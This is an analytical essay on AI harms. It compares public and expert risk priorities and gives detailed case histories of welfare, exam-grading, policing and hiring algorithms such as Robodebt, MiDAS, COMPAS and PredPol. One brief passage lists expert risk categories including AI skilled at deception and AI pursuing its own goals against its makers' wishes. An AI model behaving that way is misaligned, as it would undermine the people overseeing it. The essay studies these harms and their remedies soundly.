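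The experiments do not settle whether alarm about catastrophe distracts from other AI harms, because a person can rate every danger at ten out of ten, while a regulator has to divide limited staff between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors checking welfare and hiring software, and moves four of them to frontier AI after a burst of alarm about catastrophe. The public may be just as worried about welfare and hiring software as before, but the regulator now spends 40% less time on it. Newspapers face the same limit, as Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of carrying capacity implies.

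Alarm can also increase the budget. If the government hired six more inspectors for frontier AI, the welfare team could stay as it was, or even benefit from the new technical staff. Ratings from survey participants cannot show which of these happens. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the question of funding and regulatory attention. Hoes was also careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

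Hoes and Gilardi counted biased decisions, misinformation and job losses together as immediate harms, so their experiments also did not test whether chatbots compete with decision systems for public attention. A closer test would show some participants headlines about chatbot scandals, then ask all participants to divide a fixed number of inspectors between chatbots and welfare software.

### What the public and the experts put first

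In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% that they were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. Majorities also told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk.

In a poll that September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults what the government should prioritise (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Limiting environmental harm and growing the economy came next, followed by innovation and then competition with China.

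People's top concern, keeping AI under human control, is about a future problem that few can have experienced. This suggests that people worry about more than the harms they can see. The concern may come from news coverage or from warnings by AI companies.

Experts ranked the risks somewhat differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In total, 214 people finished all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100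 billion in losses.

Three risks tied for the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or designing weapons), competitive pressure between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These gaps are too small for the order of the five to mean much. Only false information is readily visible to an ordinary chatbot user.

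The table compares the two sets of priorities, but only loosely, because AP-NORC asked what the government should do, while Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk could become.

| Subject | Public, according to AP-NORC | Experts, according to Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Joint top priority | AI pursuing its own goals is outside the top five, with about a 17% chance of catastrophe |
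| Jobs | Joint top priority | Outside the top five, but an 11% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards |
| Environment | Important to most people | Outside the top five, but a 12% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards |
| Competition | Slightly under half want priority for competing with China | Competitive pressure is itself among the worst risks |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Not among the reported priorities | Tied for highest severity |
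| Unfair decisions about people | Not among the reported priorities | Outside the top five |

The difference over human control may be smaller than it looks, because the experts' category of dangerous capabilities includes harm from AI that acts against its makers' wishes. The public had no option for weapons, or for wrongful decisions about benefits or jobs, among the six priorities that Ortutay and Sanders reported. A poll's choice of questions can also keep a problem off the agenda, since a newspaper can't report public concern that nobody measured.

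Neither group put unfair decisions near the top, which is some evidence against the claim that such decisions deserve much more attention. But nobody can check the experts' forecasts until 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme events than people with good forecasting records. The panel put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, even with practical safeguards. The survey format may have contributed to these estimates, because people asked to spread points over several boxes tend to put a few in each.

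Experts may also be influenced by what is prominent. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth when everyone on the panel could choose three top concerns from the full list, but twentieth when specialists rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have seemed larger because they were prominent, or that the severity scale missed something. The scale has ten kinds of harm but no separate one for psychological damage. If the second explanation is right, the low rating understates the harm chatbots do.

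The scale may also understate harm from decision systems. Under its heading for unequal treatment, "systemic discrimination" counts only as minor harm, and a severe rating requires something close to apartheid. Under the heading for money, a $100 million loss counts as severe. A welfare model that discriminated against thousands of people in one city could therefore get a low rating for unfairness, unless an expert gave more weight to the human and civil rights heading, where violations affecting thousands count as substantial.

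## Case histories: welfare and exam-grading algorithms

Courts, auditors and reporters have worked out how much damage a few decision systems did, which surveys and forecasts can't establish. The best documented cases involve benefits. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people of taking money they weren't owed, and took years to compensate them. England's exam regulator, by contrast, dropped a grading algorithm four days after students got their results.

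### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services started in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. It applied a simple rule whose central step was a division, and it involved no machine learning.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview of the scheme by a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid her over a longer period, often the whole financial year. If that total didn't match her declared income, the system prompted her to explain the gap online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then treated any benefit above the resulting entitlement as a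 debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a fruit picker works for half the year, earning A$26,000 and claiming no benefits during that time. In the other half she has no work, claims A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents for each further dollar.

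| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights of picking | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | Not considered, as she made no claim | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over the 13 fortnights without work, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The penalty raises it to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 she received, although she owes nothing.

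Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who advised the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it is especially unreliable for students because the tax and academic years don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that officials couldn't possibly have done such a thing.

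The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. Under Robodebt it sent 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own site had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

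### Why exposure didn't stop Robodebt

Robodebt's harm was easy to notice for a decision system because people received bills. They could tell that a debt was wrong without seeing the code, and they could show the letter to a reporter or a member of parliament. In December 2016 and January 2017, the press and social media carried many stories about these debts, including one about a young man's suicide. The detection lag was between one and two years from the first pilots, but only about three months from the full launch.

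The government kept averaging for almost three more years. Ministers attacked the people who complained and insisted that nothing had changed. Outsiders couldn't know that in late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

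Police-patrol oversight failed here. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative in January 2017. Officials gave him a new, favourable legal opinion. When he pressed for the older one, they handed it over but falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. His April report accepted that the system was lawful, and ministers cited it against their critics from then on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

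Individual complaints did no better at first. Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the department could correct one case and continue with the others. In 2019, two claimants took their cases to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and he said averaging could not support a debt without further evidence. On 19 November 2019, the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

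The coverage came first, as the claim that public attention sets the agenda requires, but the remedy came from litigation. The publicity may have helped lawyers find clients and kept the opposition interested, though ministers had already endured the worst of it by February 2017.

Repaying the money took longer still. From 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. A judge approved the first class action settlement in June 2021, calling the scheme a "shameful chapter" and saying it had driven some people to take their own lives, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). Most of the A$1.2 billion in that headline was refunds and cancelled debts. People received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services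 Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission published its findings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out a new deal worth A$548.5 million, including costs, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. Of this, A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of A$3,800 each. The government has promised to exempt these payments from tax and benefit income tests (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but anyone who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the pilots.

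The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included opening agencies' business rules and algorithms to independent experts and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Both proposals cover automation in general, which matters because a law limited to systems that learn from data would not have covered Robodebt.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a human

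Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013, its unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared people's benefit claims with their employers' wage records. When the two didn't match, the system sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could record fraud if they didn't answer in time. State law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed amount. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015.

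Averaging was a large part of the problem in Michigan too, though the state spread wages over a quarter, while Australia often spread them over a whole year. Suppose a woman claims benefits for five weeks while out of work, then finds a job and earns $5,200 over the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her wages average $400 a week over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

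The best-known figure about MiDAS is a 93% error rate, from a state review made public in December 2016. This is the share of reviewed fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of claimants the system accused. Associated Press (2017) specified that the rate applied to cases the computer had decided.

The agency then reviewed about 28,000 further cases, in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Averaged wages explained 72% of these reversals. The drop from 93% suggests that staff caught some but far from all of the errors, although they may also have handled different kinds of case.

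Both rates may somewhat overstate the number of innocent people. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers wouldn't, so some of the people it cleared may have been overpaid. Even so, the agency had no basis for accusing them of fraud if it couldn't show which weeks they had worked.

Affected workers, their lawyers and local television exposed MiDAS. Claimants' lawyers sued in April 2015, which makes the detection lag about a year and a half. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a year of the station's reports on innocent people billed tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a few months after the lawsuit, a far quicker response than Australia's. The state's Auditor General did not publish a critical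 audit until April 2016.

People still needed compensation after the harm stopped. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a class action. Dale (2023), by then the agency's director, wrote that work on a $78 million replacement system had begun only the year before.

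Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings thirteen months before Australia began sending 20,000 letters a week. The Michigan scandal was mostly local news, but if Australian officials had known about it, they would have had a recent example of what averaging does.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch model was one part of a harsher system. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those on low incomes, and the tax authorities reclaim any excess later. From 2013, the tax authorities used what they called a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the fullest account in English of how the model worked.

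Developers built the model from past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. The model also adjusted itself as it processed more cases. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who saw the score but none of the reasons for it, and the parent's payments stopped during the review.

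One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The government argued that this didn't amount to using nationality. Amnesty disagreed, because an applicant without Dutch citizenship scored higher for that reason alone. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks.

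Civil servants also used nationality without the model, so removing the model would not have stopped the practice. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched the database for applicants with that nationality and investigated all 6,047. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The tax authorities could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature or a small shortfall in the parent's own contribution, and the model didn't set this amount either. For example, a low-income mother with a childcare bill of €12,000 would get 96% of it, or €11,520, from the state and owe €480 herself. If she paid €80 too little, the authorities could demand the full €11,520 back. A high-income family with the same bill, whose state share is a third, would have to repay about €4,000 for the same mistake.

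If a civil servant had also labelled the mother a fraudster, a debt above €3,000 would automatically have counted as intent or gross negligence, and she would have lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities had a motive to be strict, because the money they recovered had to cover the cost of their fraud detection.

The courts upheld this approach for years. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, began to allow smaller repayments only in October 2019. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes the head of the Dutch data protection authority describing the court's earlier rulings against parents as "of an unprecedented seriousness".

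Nobody can divide the harm exactly between the model and the repayment rules, but imagining a change to each one separately helps. If the authorities had chosen by lottery which parents to check and kept the same repayment rules, fewer of the victims would have had foreign roots, but families who made small mistakes would still have faced ruin. If they had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents actually owed, the discrimination and suspended payments would have remained, but most of the large debts would not have. The model therefore had a large effect on which families suffered and much less on how severely they suffered. Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

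The harm to families became public long before the model did. A lawyer for some of the parents, a few members of parliament, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pieced the story together from case files, official answers and leaked documents. In 2017 the ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and in 2018, five years after the model came into use, the case became a national scandal. The data protection authority did not report on the misuse of nationality data until July 2020. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), officials should have deleted records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018.

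In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that summer, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, at a cost of at least €570 million. No chatbot reply has caused nearly as large a political reaction, as Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop using data-driven profiling, which it still used to look for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

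### Rotterdam and Amsterdam: looking inside the model

In Rotterdam, reporters at Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* were able to rerun the model itself, using the city's code and the training data it had accidentally released. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. They also tested profiles that combined characteristics, such as a struggling single mother, because in a decision tree a combination can affect the score quite differently from each characteristic alone.

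Some of the model's faults were simpler than bias. Caseworkers wrote comments about claimants, but the model recorded only whether a comment existed, so praise and suspicion counted the same. The training data included too few young people to support conclusions about them. It also mixed random checks with investigations of groups that officials already suspected, and a model trained on such data partly learns whom officials chose to investigate. Experts who reviewed the city's own performance figures judged the model little better than chance.

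No claimant could have complained about how the model handled comments, because that was visible only in the code and data. The city had already paused the model in 2021, so the reporters' work explained a harm that had stopped. Rotterdam has no compensation scheme like the national one, perhaps because it's hard to say which claimants would not have been investigated without the model.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* published a joint account of the attempt in June 2025. The city's model, called Smart Check, scored new welfare applications to decide which needed a closer look. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it produced its scores, and they consulted outside experts. A council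 that represents benefit recipients still opposed the project.

Although the model didn't use nationality, in early tests it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, presumably because the remaining characteristics differed between the groups. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training until the gap nearly closed. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without finding more genuine problems. The city cancelled the project that November.

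Amsterdam's pilot shows that a city can find such a failure early if it compares a model with its own caseworkers and is willing to drop it. If Rotterdam had run the same comparison in 2017, it might have spared its claimants four years under its model. One pilot in one city can't prove that fair welfare models are impossible, and three months of applications is a small sample for measuring error rates in several groups. Amsterdam's decision got little notice at the time, as one would expect if attention goes to harm that has already happened.

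### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had teachers estimate each student's grade in each subject and rank the students from strongest to weakest. It then set most of the estimates aside because it expected teachers to be generous. Instead, it used a statistical model that took the grades the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject and adjusted them for the 2020 students' previous exam results. It assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order.

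If the calculation allowed a class of 20 a single A, the top-ranked student got it and the second-ranked student got a B, even if her work was just as good. An outstanding student at a school with a weak record therefore had little chance of a top grade. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades because the model had too little data, and such classes were more common in private schools.

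Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Teachers had been generous, since the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third. The model kept the national totals in line with earlier years, but it did so by giving some students grades that their own work didn't justify.

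People had foreseen problems with Ofqual's grading method. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual expert help in April, but refused the terms of a confidentiality agreement. In July, a parliamentary committee warned that the method could be unfair to some groups. The design was no worse in August than in July, but by then students were appearing on television with their results.

### Why four days and not three years

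The number of victims doesn't explain the speed of the response. Ofqual's model lowered roughly 280,000 grades, but it affected fewer students than that because most take three subjects. Robodebt refunds went to 381,000 people. The Dutch affair harmed far fewer families than either of these cases, and it brought down a government only slowly.

Timing explains more. The students all got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their classmates' and had teachers who knew what they had estimated, so the problem was detected within hours. Australia's experience suggests that reaching everyone at once matters less for the remedy, though, because Robodebt also affected many people at once and was in the headlines within months. The exam results also came with a deadline, since universities were filling their places that month and a correction in 2023 would have been useless. And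 Scotland had reversed its own similar system on 11 August, a week after its results, which made it harder for ministers in London to keep theirs.

The victims' social standing probably mattered too. A-level students live in every constituency, many have parents with time and connections, and nobody could accuse them of cheating, because the government had cancelled the exams. Australian ministers, by contrast, could present Robodebt's victims as people who had taken taxpayers' money. Michigan is a partial counterexample. Its agency stopped making automatic fraud findings within months, even though the victims were unemployed people it had accused of fraud. But the agency was already facing a lawsuit, and the victims waited two more years for refunds.

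A cheap remedy may have been at least as important. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, so the government could switch to them overnight at little direct cost. The Australian government had budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, and admitting the error meant giving up the savings and refunding people. On this evidence, the release of all the results at once explains why the exam algorithm's faults became known so quickly, while the deadline, the students' standing and the ready alternative explain why ministers gave way. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of those last three factors. A better test would be a case in which software wrongly billed well-off people one at a time.

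The table below includes only systems whose harms came to light, so its lags are probably shorter than those of decision systems in general. The Dutch tax office's separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters nearly stayed hidden. It held 270,000 names, including those of children, and ran from 2013 until *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed it in 2020, according to Dutch News' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021). A precursor dated from 2001. Without the childcare scandal, reporters might not have examined the office so closely.

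The table leaves out Amsterdam, whose system never went beyond a pilot. The time to remedy runs until the practice stopped or, in the Dutch case, until compensation was promised.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Rotterdam | England's exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it computed | Average fortnightly pay, then a debt | Risk that an application was incorrect | Mismatches between claims and wages, then a fraud finding | Risk of welfare fraud | Grades, from school records and teachers' rankings |
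| Type of system | Fixed rule | Self-learning model | Mostly fixed rules | Machine learning | Statistical formula |
| Start | 2015 pilots, full launch September 2016 | 2013 | October 2013 | 2017 | 13 August 2020 |
| People affected | About 381,000 refunded | 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021 | 53,633 fraud cases, many of them wrong | About 30,000 scored, 1,000 a year investigated | Roughly 280,000 grades lowered |
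| Who exposed it | Recipients and the press | A lawyer, members of parliament and reporters | Claimants, lawyers and local television | City auditors, then reporters | Students and teachers |
| How they got access | Debt letters | Case files, official answers and leaks | Fraud notices and court filings | Official access, then code and leaked data | Their own results and Ofqual's figures |
| Detection lag | 1 to 2 years from the pilots, 3 months from launch | 5 years, or 7 for the nationality data | About 1.5 years | 4 years, or 6 for the full account | Hours |
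| Time to remedy | Almost 3 years | About 2 years | A few months to stop, over 2 years for refunds | Paused in the year of the audit | 4 days |
| Paid or repealed | A$746 million refunded, A$1.751 billion written off, about A$587 million in compensation paid or approved | At least €30,000 per parent | $20.8 million in refunds, $20 million settlement | Model dropped, no general compensation | Teachers' grades restored |

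## Case histories: policing and hiring algorithms

People affected by policing and hiring algorithms often see only an ordinary decision, such as an arrest or a rejection email, that someone could have made without software. The harm was more visible to Robodebt's victims, who received bills, and to students in England, who received grades. Reporters, researchers and lawyers have still examined several policing and hiring systems, and the best-known investigation came out more than six years before ChatGPT.

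### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It based the scores on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in by staff from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Broward County in Florida began using the tool in 2008 to help decide whom to release before trial.

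In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported how well the scores had worked there. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 18,000 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched their names and dates of birth to county court records, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants.

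Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that 61% of the defendants COMPAS rated likely to reoffend did so, but only 20% of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to commit one. The errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

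Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score doesn't know who will reoffend, so she needs to know how often such scores are right. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. By this standard, called predictive parity, a score meant about the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had their figures right. The invented example below shows how a tool can satisfy Northpointe's standard and fail ProPublica's.

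| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 27% (160 of 600) |

The tool is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more flags, and at the same reliability more flags mean more mistakes. Group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so those mistakes affect a larger share of them. In general, if *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders flagged and *v* the share of flags that are right, the false-positive rate is *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.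 When *p* differs between groups, at least one of *t*, *v* and the false-positive rate must differ too.

A court could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making the tool's results worse in another way. It could wrongly flag 80 more people in group B, which would raise that group's rate to 40%, but then only half of the group's flags would be correct. Or it could flag fewer people in group A while keeping 60% of that group's flags correct. To match group B's rate of 27%, it would then have to miss 300 of group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 200. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved versions of this result in 2016. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

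The mathematics doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Courts still have to decide which errors matter most, and a person wrongly held in jail may reasonably care more about false positives than about what a score means to a judge. The records also show charges rather than crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, more of the offences committed there will lead to a charge, and some of the measured difference in reoffending will result from how the police work.

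ProPublica published its data, so others could check the work. Downey, in *Predicting Crime*, uses the data to teach students to recalculate the error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters selected people for the two-year comparison, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake made the scores look more reliable than they were, but it barely changed the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

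A Broward defendant could learn his own score but couldn't tell from it that the errors differed by race, because that pattern appeared only when someone compared thousands of cases. He couldn't check the calculation either, since Northpointe regarded it as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had already challenged that secrecy in court before the article came out. In July 2016, the state's Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores, provided that they received written warnings about the tool's limits. COMPAS drew worldwide attention after eight years of low visibility in Broward, but American courts still use it.

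### Predicting where crime will happen

PredPol, a California company, sold police forces daily predictions of where crime would occur. Its software used the type, place and time of past crimes in police records to mark boxes about 500 feet across for officers to patrol. People who lived in a marked box might notice more patrol cars, but they couldn't see the prediction.

In 2021, reporters at The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol crime predictions for 38 American cities and counties, which they had found on an unsecured server. Areas with more Black and Latino residents tended to get more predictions, as did poorer areas. PredPol objected to the use of documents from the internet but accepted that they appeared to be its own. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, since reported crime may have been higher in those areas, possibly because police were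 already there to record it.

The Markup tested PredPol's accuracy in 2023, using 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. The reporters left out boxes that officers had patrolled, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. Fewer than 100 predictions, under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. That rate is hard to judge on its own because burglaries and robberies are rare in any one box on any one day. A fairer test would compare PredPol's boxes with boxes picked by an experienced officer or at random. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions and had dropped the product.

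Los Angeles, one of PredPol's first customers, stopped using the software in April 2020, citing budget constraints. A year earlier, the police department's inspector general could not determine whether it reduced crime, and local campaigners had opposed it for years. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023, and the maker of ShotSpotter hired its engineers.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people instead of places, estimating who was likely to be involved in a shooting. By 2017 the published version covered almost 400,000 people. The research organisation RAND had studied an early version with 426 names and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police seem to have used it partly as a list of suspects. The department retired the list in November 2019.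 Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

### A face match behind an arrest

Police can use facial recognition early in an investigation and leave it out of the case they bring to court. The software converts a face from a security camera into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for mugshots or driving licence photos, and returns a ranked list of similar faces. An analyst picks one, and a detective may then show a witness that person's picture in a photo line-up. Because the software has found someone who looks like the culprit, the witness may well choose him even if he is innocent, and the file will record an eyewitness identification.

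Robert Williams learned by accident that a facial recognition match had led to his arrest. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. When he held the camera image next to his face to show that they didn't match, a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in November 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, where he had never been. The officer who sought the warrant had written only that a "credible source" had identified Reid. Reid's lawyer and reporters had to work out that the source was a face match.

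Such omissions seem to be common. In 2024, *The Washington Post* collected records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states in which police had used facial recognition, and found that officers often hadn't told the defendants. Some police reports said only that officers had identified the suspect "through investigative means".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, keeps a list of documented wrongful arrests. Mengesha and colleagues count ten cases on the list through the end of 2024, in eight states, including two a year from 2022 to 2024. By April 2026 the ACLU had found more than a dozen. The people on the list either sued or talked to the press. Someone who accepted a plea bargain, or whom police released after a day without explanation, would probably not be on it.

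No one counts the searches that state and local police run, either. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 by April 2023, and 54 of 268 cities in a sample used the technology in 2020. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolate from the earlier trend that about a third of jurisdictions used it in 2025, with a plausible range from a quarter to more than half. If police nationwide ran a million searches, for example, and one in 100,000 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be ten victims and the list would be nearly complete. If one in 1,000 did, there would be 1,000 victims and the list would be missing almost all of them. Existing records can't rule out either rate.

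A settlement with Williams may help narrow the range for Detroit. In June 2024, the city agreed to pay him $300,000, to stop arresting people based on a face match alone, and to review every case since 2017 in which officers had used a match to get an arrest warrant. The review is a form of police-patrol oversight, but it began only because a detective revealed more than they should have.

### Rejections that look alike

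Discrimination in hiring is hard for its victims to see because most applicants fail anyway. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and screening software passes 100 of the men and 50 of the women. The 450 rejected women get the same email as the 400 rejected men. A woman who knows she was well qualified may suspect something, but so may many of the men. The disparity becomes visible only when someone compares the pass rates, which are 20% for men and 10% for women.

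New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to make that comparison. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It covers software that substantially helps to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditor calculates results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them.

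The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. In the example, the ratio for women is 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it. But publishing the ratio also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so employers have a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

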